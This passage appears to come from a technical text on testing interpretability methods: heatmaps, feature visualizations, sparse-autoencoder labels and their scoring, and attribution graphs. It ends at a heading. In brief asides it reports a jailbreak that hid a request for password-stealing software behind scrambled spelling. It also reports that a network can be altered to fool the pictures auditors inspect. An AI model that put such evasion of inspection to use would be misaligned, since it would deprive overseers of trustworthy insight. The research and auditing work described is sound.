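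A complete attribution method can give an input the same credit in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that input. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method with its baseline at 0 must give the input a credit of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Completeness makes the credit equal the change in output from the distant baseline, while the user wants to know how the output changes near x = 1.

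The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, so heatmaps for a particular trained network may be far more reliable. It doesn't apply to plain gradients, which aren't complete. It does show that satisfying these axioms doesn't guarantee that a method's maps can answer a question about local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question concretely, then testing it directly by changing the feature and rerunning the model as often as necessary. A moderator who wants to know whether the detector reacted to the mug in a review photograph would do better to replace the mug and check the new score than to study the heatmap's colours on it, provided that the altered photograph still resembles the ones the detector learned from.

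## Checking the pictures and labels given to internal features

A user can test a heatmap by changing the one input it describes and running the model again, but a picture or label for an internal feature applies to every input the model might receive. A user who sees a drooping ear next to a channel will expect that channel to activate on floppy-eared dogs but not on most other things, even in photographs nobody has tried yet. Researchers have tested pictures and labels by turning such expectations into predictions and counting how many are correct.

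### How the network processes a synthetic picture

A feature visualization, the optimized picture of a feature, is a reliable guide to that feature only if the network processes the picture in much the same way as ordinary photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this.

They used the last layer of GoogLeNet, the network behind the floppy-ear interface, because each unit there stands for a known class. For the "cat" unit, for example, they made a picture, fed it into the network and recorded the activations in every layer. They then measured how similar these activations were to the ones that real cat photographs produce, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how a layer's units rank by activation strength for two images.

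A raw correlation is hard to interpret, so they fixed the scale with two comparisons that involve only photographs. Two photographs of the same class set the upper end, and photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane, set the lower end:

rescaled similarity = (*r*_picture − *r*_different) / (*r*_same − *r*_different)

A rescaled similarity of 1 means the synthetic cat resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 means it resembles one no more than a photograph of an airplane does. In a made-up example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.50 in some layer, a cat and an airplane photograph at 0.30, and a cat photograph and the synthetic picture at 0.32, the rescaled similarity is 0.1.

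The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from a photograph in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, so a good synthetic image of a cat should activate the same units there as a photograph of a cat. They conclude that these synthetic images don't explain how the network processes natural images. The higher similarity near the output is weak evidence against this, since two inputs can activate the same final units through different paths in the network.

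The check covers only class units, because nobody knows for certain what a hidden channel such as the floppy-ear detector responds to, so it is weaker evidence about the pictures that most interfaces show. Part of the gap is to be expected, since cat photographs often include sofas and a picture that isolates what drives the "cat" unit should leave the sofa out. But this seems unlikely to explain why the similarity is close to zero across most of the network. Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes it could still mislead people in some other way.

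They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to change its pictures completely while hardly affecting its behaviour on photographs, and they advise outside auditors not to rely on such pictures.

### What the peak of a function reveals about the rest

An ideal pair of feature visualizations would show the exact inputs that activate a feature most and least. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well a user could predict the feature's activation for any other image, given those two inputs and the activation at each.

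A user who ignores the pictures can guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation and never be off by more than half the range. The theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the pictures guarantees anything better. For any unit and any method of prediction, there is another unit with the same two pictures and the same two extreme activations for which the method is off by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that the pictures can't guarantee a right answer even to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

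A one-variable example shows why. Let *x* be the droopiness of an ear, from 0 to 1, and compare two detectors:

*f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x*²⁰

Both detectors have an activation of 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so they get identical pictures. For a fairly droopy ear with *x* = 0.8, the first detector has an activation of 0.8 and the second about 0.01. Knowing that activation always rises with droopiness wouldn't help the user tell the detectors apart, because that is true of both.

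The guarantee fails even for functions that only increase and for simple convex functions. It holds for constant functions and for straight-line functions of one input variable, where the two end points determine every value in between. If users know that the activation changes only slowly from one image to the next, they can at least tell which extreme is closer. Nobody knows of any such property for a channel in an image network.

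Like the theorem on attribution methods by Bilodeau and colleagues, this theorem describes the worst case and does not establish how often real channels behave like *g*. Geirhos and colleagues say that feature visualizations remain useful for analysing what a network represents, but recommend using them to explore and form a guess about a feature, not to confirm it. They also recommend showing real images alongside the visualizations, but warn that someone can manipulate those images too.

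### What people can predict from the pictures

Experiments with people can test how much the pictures reveal about real channels. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a GoogLeNet channel, some that activate it strongly and some that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. In one condition the reference images were synthetic, and in another they were photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

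Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, the baseline, and 82% with synthetic pictures, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

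When participants saw one reference image instead of nine, and no images of weak activation, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic picture. The 65% figure is the relevant one for an interface that shows one icon per feature, as the 2018 interface did. All these figures are close to a best case, because the two photographs in each trial came from the top and bottom of the channel's activation range, and photographs from the middle would be harder to tell apart.

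The success of photographs doesn't prove that participants understood what drives a channel. In this first task, a participant could answer correctly by matching dogs' heads with dogs' heads, even if the channel responded only to ears.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether participants could tell which part of an image causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more strongly. Each condition had 50 participants, recruited online.

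| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | about 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

People scored 60% on the second task with no reference images, probably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the sky. Synthetic pictures added about 7 percentage points. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch each added about as much. The two lead researchers took the test and scored in the same range.

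If synthetic pictures isolated the cause of an activation better than photographs do, the advantage should have appeared here. Both experiments used one network and the 2017 visualization method, so a later method might do better. Until someone shows that one does, designers have good reason to put several photographs next to every synthetic picture rather than show it alone.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

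Some problems come from the units themselves and would remain even if the pictures were perfect. For a polysemantic neuron that responds to both cats and cars, optimization may produce a cat's face. A user who later sees the neuron active on a photograph of a car will look for a cat-like shape that isn't there. Borowski and colleagues point to a related problem with showing only extremes. A pattern that brings a unit to 70% of its maximum may never appear in the picture, even though it accounts for much of the unit's usual activity.

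The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Each neuron then takes part in many features. If only a few features are active at a time, an activation vector **x** is a short sum:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ, with nearly every *z* equal to 0

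Here **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *z*ⱼ is how strongly it is active. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and strengths together by reducing reconstruction error while limiting how many features can be active at once.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features per autoencoder, far more than people can examine by hand. Language models therefore write most of the labels, including those that name the nodes of attribution graphs, and also grade the labels.

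### How a language model writes and scores a label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure:

1. They ran a large body of text through the model and recorded how strongly the feature activated on each token (a word or part of a word).
2. They collected up to 15 of the passages with the strongest activation.
3. They gave these passages to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
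4. They assembled a test set of 100 passages, of which 50 activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 didn't activate it.
5. They gave the description and the test passages to a second copy of GPT-4o mini, which had to predict for each passage whether the feature was active.
6. The label's score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

In detection, a scorer reads passages and uses the feature's label to decide which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. In simulation, it predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

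All three variants test a label's predictions, which is a better way to judge it than asking whether it sounds sensible. The test passages should be held out from the label writer, but they aren't always. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that delphi, an open-source labelling program, used the same random seed to draw the examples for writing labels and the examples for testing them. As a result, the label writer had also been given 10 of the 50 activating test examples for every feature.

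### What a 90% score means for a rare feature

Test sets often contain about as many activating passages as non-activating ones, or else the researchers report balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts judged correctly + share of non-activating texts judged correctly)

Most features are rarely active in ordinary text, which affects how to interpret a label's balanced accuracy. For example, a feature might activate on 1% of texts and have the label "legal language". If the label predicts correctly for 90% of the texts that activate the feature and 90% of those that don't, its balanced accuracy is 90%.

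Out of 10,000 texts, 100 activate the feature, and 90 of these match the label. Of the 9,900 that don't activate it, 990 also match the label. So only 90 of the 1,080 texts that match the label, about 8%, activate the feature.

How much this matters depends on whether someone uses the label to interpret the feature's activity or to predict it. When the feature is active on a text, a user will find legal language there nine times out of ten. But the feature stays inactive on eleven out of twelve legal texts, so the label is a poor guide to when it will activate, and inactivity doesn't show that a text contains no legal language. The feature may respond to something much narrower, such as clauses about ending a contract, in which case the label is too broad.

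For half of the passages matching the label to activate the feature, the label would have to correctly exclude 99.1% of the non-activating passages. A test with 50 non-activating passages can't establish that. Even if the scorer gets all 50 right, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 13% of the matching passages would activate the feature. To detect labels that are too broad, an evaluator needs many more non-activating passages, or ones chosen because they fit the label.

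### High scores for near-random features

A good score should also be compared with the score a poor autoencoder would get on the same test. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models, mainly the small open model Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with deliberately handicapped ones. In the most successful handicapped version, every feature started from a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that direction, so it could turn by no more than about 37 degrees.

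The handicapped baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, measured by the label score, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. The baselines also came close on two other standard tests. One measures how well a single feature tracks a concept such as sentiment (0.69 for the baseline, 0.72 for the trained autoencoder). The other swaps feature values to change one fact about a city without changing the others (0.73 and 0.72).

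Saying that random features get labels as good as learned ones would be an exaggeration, because with a cosine similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training, and the part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature activates could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues set that part at random and kept it fixed, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The label score therefore depends on whether the activation patterns were learned, but hardly on whether training found the right directions, which is what an analyst hopes to learn from it.

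They also tested whether autoencoders find the right features by training four kinds on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The usual measure of success is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were far more common than others, all four kinds reached about 71%. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

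The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can miss nearly all the rare ones and still reconstruct well. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a closely related design, came close to only 3 of the 3,200.

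The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike those in a real network, and the data were built to fit the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the method, which seems fair. Someone reading a label therefore can't conclude from good reconstruction or a good label score that the network uses the feature as a unit.

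### Shortcuts in the scoring data

Test examples can reveal the correct answers without the label. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse features and their labels. The runs covered 500 randomly chosen features of the language model GPT-2 small. The activating examples were 17-token windows cut around the point where the feature was most active, so in 91.3% of them the peak fell on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

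The rule's exact score is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code and infer which version was used. If the marks in the non-activating examples fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly ahead. But a second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of position, scored 0.969.

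The scorers may not exploit these shortcuts. The language models rarely followed the ninth-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such examples per scorer. Chen also used simulation scores for 49 features to test whether the shortcut changes which features look well labelled. The ranking on the stored examples agreed fairly well with the ranking on cleaner ones (a correlation of 0.73), and a preplanned test didn't show that the shortcut had reordered the features. With one scorer and so few features, the test could have missed a modest reordering. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored examples to 0.331 on the cleaner ones, but the cleaner windows were also longer and had a different mix of examples.

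On this evidence, the level of a published score is a poor guide to the quality of the label, though the order of the scores may be reliable. Chen proposes cutting the windows at random offsets, so that the peak can fall anywhere, and marking non-activating examples the same way as activating ones. The second fix has only been proposed so far. Evaluators should also report the best score any rule can get without reading the label, and repeat the scoring with the labels shuffled among features.

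Labels can pass the shuffling test. On the cleaner windows, a commercial model scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A small open model scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The scorers evidently got information from the labels, though they predicted the activations only moderately well.

### Why a label fails

A low score can result from the label's wording or from the feature itself, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool that experts use to sort features into five categories. Some failures need a better label, while others need the autoencoder retrained or the feature discarded.

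| Category | What the expert finds | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The label fits the pattern in the examples | No fault |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Label |
| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic, domain or tone | Label |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Autoencoder |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Autoencoder |

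Incoherent splitting is easy to miss because each label can look correct by itself. One expert found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. A user who relied on the first feature to find such words would miss a very common one, and the feature's own examples would not show the gap.

Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. Each judged around a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended the judgements to the rest. They classed 45–51% of the features as well explained and 43–46% as noisy. By their account, most failures therefore came from the autoencoder, and rewording the explanations wouldn't have helped. A rule based on scores alone passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained, while the experts identified 67–87% of them as noisy.

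These numbers are rough. They were checked against one researcher's judgement of 233 features, made with help from a language model. On a measure that averages performance over the five categories (1 is perfect), each expert's full set of labels scored 0.37–0.41, barely above the score-only rule's 0.36. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60–0.65, but the classifier's extensions scored only 0.23–0.29, and the totals for all 16,384 features depend mostly on those extensions. Pooling the three experts raised the result to 0.62. The finding about noisy features is more useful, because filtering features by label score would let many of them through.

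### What to inspect before believing a label

The first check is whether a label fits examples from the feature's full range of activation. Label writers often see only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, so the label may fit only those. Kim and colleagues drew five examples from each of four bands of activation strength, a sample small enough to read in a minute or two. If the label fits only the top band, a moderate activation on the current input is poor evidence that the concept is present. It is best to read the examples before the label. One expert in their study read the machine-written summaries first and later reversed three judgements, which Kim and colleagues attributed to anchoring.

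An evaluator can next look for counterexamples, which are texts that should activate the feature if the label is right but don't. For "legal language", they could try a statute, a tenancy agreement and a scene from a courtroom drama. Another good test is to reword a text that activates the feature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In autoencoders for GPT-2, this rate fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features as the researchers enlarged the autoencoder and let more features be active at once, but it stayed above 0.95 for common features.

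Huang and colleagues identified the number of features allowed to be active as the cause. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497 on average, while the size of the dictionary made little difference. These were TopK autoencoders, which keep only the highest-scoring features for each input. A feature just above the cut-off can drop out after a small change in wording, although the evidence for it has hardly changed. On the paraphrase, 94.1% of the active features nearest the cut-off dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. They acknowledge that some rare features may legitimately track wording rather than meaning. A good label for such a feature would mention the wording.

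Any score needs a random baseline beside it, because the difference between the two is more informative than the score itself. Shuffling the labels takes only another round of scoring. Training a handicapped autoencoder takes longer, but Korznikov and colleagues needed only about 12 hours on one processor for each of theirs. A label score of 0.90 is 0.03 above their baseline.

Finally, a label describes when a feature activates, but a user who wants to explain a decision needs to know how the feature affects the output, and finding that out takes an intervention. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared label scores with success at steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its text towards the feature's concept. Across 90 autoencoders, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was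 about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with better label scores also worked better for steering in about 65% of pairs. When they kept only the features with the strongest effect on the model's next-word predictions, the relationship disappeared.

Wang and colleagues compared whole autoencoders, so their result doesn't show that any particular label is wrong about its feature's effect. But a user can't infer that effect from the label score and has to test it on the specific input, by strengthening or removing the feature and watching the output. The feature's value should stay within its normal range, as the validity condition for faithfulness requires. If removing "legal language" leaves the answer unchanged, the label may still be accurate, but the feature probably wasn't a reason for that answer, unless another feature compensated for its removal.

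## Checking a graph of the model's internal steps

An attribution graph shows the estimated effects of many features at once, as arrows leading from the words of a prompt, through the features, to the model's answer. The arrows describe a substitute model that researchers build for that one prompt. Each stage of building it leaves something out, and readers can see only some of these omissions in the graph.

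### From a prompt to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method developed at Anthropic. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the right initial in the right place to "DAG".

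Language models of this type alternate between attention, which carries information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Because a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a second network that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features. In their "cross-layer" version, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs produces a replacement model.

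The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers measure the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as a fixed quantity, so that the replacement model produces exactly the original's output on that prompt. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in. A reader can see how much of the answer depends on them, but not what they represent.

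Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, at the values they had in the original run. They do the same with the scale factors that keep activations within a normal range. One feature's direct effect on a later one then becomes linear:

effect of *s* on *t* = *aₛ* × *w*ₛ→ₜ

Here *aₛ* is the activation of the earlier feature, and *w*ₛ→ₜ is the rate at which the later feature's input rises with it. This is the activation-times-slope formula from the floppy-ear interface, except that freezing keeps the slope constant. The arrows into a feature therefore add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold is applied. This sum is exact for the corrected replacement model, but may not be for the original model.

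Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits the step in which attention picks out "Sally" because that word came after the previous "Aunt". No node marks the gap, so a reader who doesn't know about frozen attention may mistake the graph for a full explanation.

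A standard graph also leaves out features that stayed inactive, and their absence is equally hard to notice. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Haiku. To explain why the model invented an answer, one has to know why those "can't answer" features were off, but the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to the model.

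Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. For a prompt about another invented acronym, they report how the choice changes the graph:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
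|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score, explained below, counts removed nodes as errors. A reader who sees only the 27-node version, without its score, cannot tell how much is missing.

Finally, people group the remaining nodes by hand. For instance, they put three features that respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts into one box, because only the initial D matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case they needed. Their box for Michael Jordan includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. Including it may be reasonable if it contributes to "basketball" on this prompt, but a reader can't judge that decision from the box's name. The labels inside the boxes also have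 all the weaknesses of other feature labels.

The resulting simplified diagrams are the easiest to read and the least tested. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as "this is a math problem".

### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start by rescaling the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of the rescaled sizes of its arrows, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

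The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' immediate inputs that don't come from error nodes, with more weight given to inputs whose receiving node has more influence on the output.

In a small made-up graph, the output gets half its input from feature A and half from feature B. All of A's input comes from the prompt. B gets 40% of its input from the prompt and 60% from an error node. This gives three paths:

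| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Prompt → A → output | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Prompt → B → output | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Error node → B → output | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

The replacement score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and each feature has a weight of 0.5. The output and A have no error inputs, and 40% of B's inputs are free of error, so the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.85. The completeness score is higher because B gets partial credit for being a known feature, although most of what activated B is unknown. A reader who looked only one step back from the output would find no error inputs.

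Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. Scores from a single prompt may not be typical of the method.

The gap between 0.61 and 0.37 probably comes from path length. If 80% of the input at every step is free of error, the share traceable to the prompt is 64% after two steps and 41% after four. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths. On a prompt about capital cities, for example, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version.

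Neither score reflects the direction of an effect, because the calculation uses the size of each arrow without its sign. The scores also leave out everything that freezing removed, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still not explain why the model attended to "Sally".

### Why a high score doesn't establish the mechanism

A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs, and there can be more than one way to do that. Suppose two internal signals, *a* and *b*, are always equal in the training text. The original model computes its answer from *a*, while the transcoder learns to compute it from *b*. The transcoder makes no errors, so the replacement score can be perfect, but the graph shows the wrong cause. Setting *a* to zero while leaving *b* alone would change the original model's answer but not the replacement model's.

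Something similar may happen in real graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed that path into first-layer features and hid a sequence in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also goes through these steps, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it. The cross-layer design scores better and is easier to read, but it can give a less accurate account of the model's steps.

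Another possible case is addition. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs show features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier suggested that the two accounts might largely be compatible, because the features could be coarse and fine versions of the same method. Even so, someone who had only the graph would not have guessed at a helix.

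The replacement score can fall even when the replacement model's predictions get closer to the original model's. Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the two models' predictions closer together. The difference between the predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Testing the arrows on the original model

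To test a graph, researchers change a feature's contribution inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. If the graph has an arrow from "Analytics" to "say DA_", suppressing the "Analytics" features should weaken "say DA_" and make "DAG" less likely. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a group of features at once. In the acronym example, the effects were as expected.

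The sum 36 + 59 is a sharper test. Haiku's graph shows one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the other mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91. The graph was a correct guide to which pathway would be disrupted, but not to what the model would answer. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18), but not the 1 in 91 (6 + 6 = 12).

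These experiments are a weaker test of the graph than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen while they made the changes, so the tests couldn't reveal errors caused by freezing it. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to agree with the graph, because both depend on the same fixed weights. Only the indirect effects really test the graph. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will weaken B more or less automatically, so the effect on C is the informative result.

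The researchers also had some freedom in setting up the tests. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values. Reversing the single "say _A" feature in the acronym graph had only a minor effect, and the effect was clear only at five times that strength. They attribute this to the features capturing only part of each mechanism. That may be right, but the model may also never have encountered such extreme values in training, in which case the result fails the validity condition for faithfulness.

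In a more systematic test that avoids handpicking features, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, on 20 prompts and recorded how the downstream features changed. The Spearman rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model. Influence has no sign, so the test doesn't show whether the graph correctly identified which features help and which inhibit.

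The agreement also gets worse with distance. In another experiment, the researchers made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged further with each layer, much more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they get better replacement scores. A single arrow between nearby layers therefore deserves more confidence than an explanation that runs from the first layer to the last.

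### A test of 86 graphs in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that creates a picture from a text prompt by removing noise in several steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one internal feature, such as a feature for cats' eyes, at one position and one step, not the whole picture.

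They tested 86 graphs by ablation in the original model. From each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on the others, removed one at a time at its own position, and measured the change in the other 29. For each graph, they correlated the size of the changes across the resulting 870 ordered pairs with the influence in the graph. They ran the rest of the model unmodified, so attention could respond to the change, which makes this a harder test than one with frozen attention.

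| | Graphs for image features (51) | Graphs for text features (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target explained by features | 46% | 84% |
| Share left to error nodes | 30% | 3.5% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman), mean | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Rank correlation, lowest to highest | 0.346 to 0.895 | 0.323 to 0.730 |
| Linear correlation (Pearson), mean | 0.769 | 0.744 |

Error nodes accounted for far less in the graphs for text features, yet those graphs ranked the effects of ablation less accurately. This is direct evidence that a more complete graph isn't necessarily more faithful, although the two groups also differ in how evenly influence is spread among the features.

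The linear correlation is higher than the rank correlation in both groups because a few strong links dominate it. Among weaker links, pairs with about the same influence in the graph could differ tenfold or more in their measured effects. A reader can therefore trust the strongest links more than the order of the weaker ones. The correlation also varies between graphs, with a mean of 0.676 but a value of 0.346 for one graph, so a reader can't assume that their own graph is close to the mean.

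Mazur and colleagues chose the 86 targets by looking through roughly 2,000 features, building about 150 graphs, and keeping those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the targets weren't a random sample. They say they didn't select graphs based on whether an intervention had worked, which would avoid the worst kind of selection. But graphs that suggest no hypothesis may well be less faithful, so the correlations could be higher than they would be for graphs in general. The test also used the graphs before pruning, so it doesn't directly check the smaller versions that people read.

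Mazur and colleagues repeated the test on two other image generators, with 20 targets at four noise levels each. The median rank correlations were 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium, compared with 0.69 for the first model's image features.

They also compared the graph with simpler ways of choosing which features to change. Asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. Suppressing a single "red" feature gave the requested colour in 56.2% of images across eight such prompts. Also suppressing three features picked from the graph raised this to 82.1%. Instead picking three that tend to be active at the same time as the "red" feature, which requires no graph, gave 76.7%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The features picked from the graph did less damage, destroying the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the features picked without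 it. One annotator, who didn't know which method had produced each image, judged all the images.

A graph should also correctly show which features have little effect. In an experiment on reflections in water, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two features whose direct contribution, according to the graph, was about 1% of the main feature's, and all 85 images stayed the same. Anyone who tests a graph can include a control like this. A large enough change to almost any feature might alter the output, and testing only the features that look important wouldn't reveal that.

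### Prompts on which the method fails

The published examples favour the method. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention wasn't central to the computation, and that in many other cases frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". They don't say how many prompts fall into each group, so readers can't estimate from the paper how likely a new graph is to be informative.

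One failure involves a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer, "B", leads back to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these mattered. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

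In another case, the prompt disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, and the researchers wanted to know what had triggered the refusal. They couldn't trace the refusal features back to the prompt because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Transcoders are likely to do badly on text unlike their training data, and attempts to trick a model often use such text, so anyone using graphs to investigate misuse can expect this problem. Lindsey and colleagues likewise report that error nodes are often too common for them to trace the important steps.

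A reader can at least see this second kind of failure. The graph for the multiple-choice question, by contrast, looks tidy, and only a reader who asks how the model knew the date will notice that the graph doesn't show it.

### Graphs on Neuronpedia

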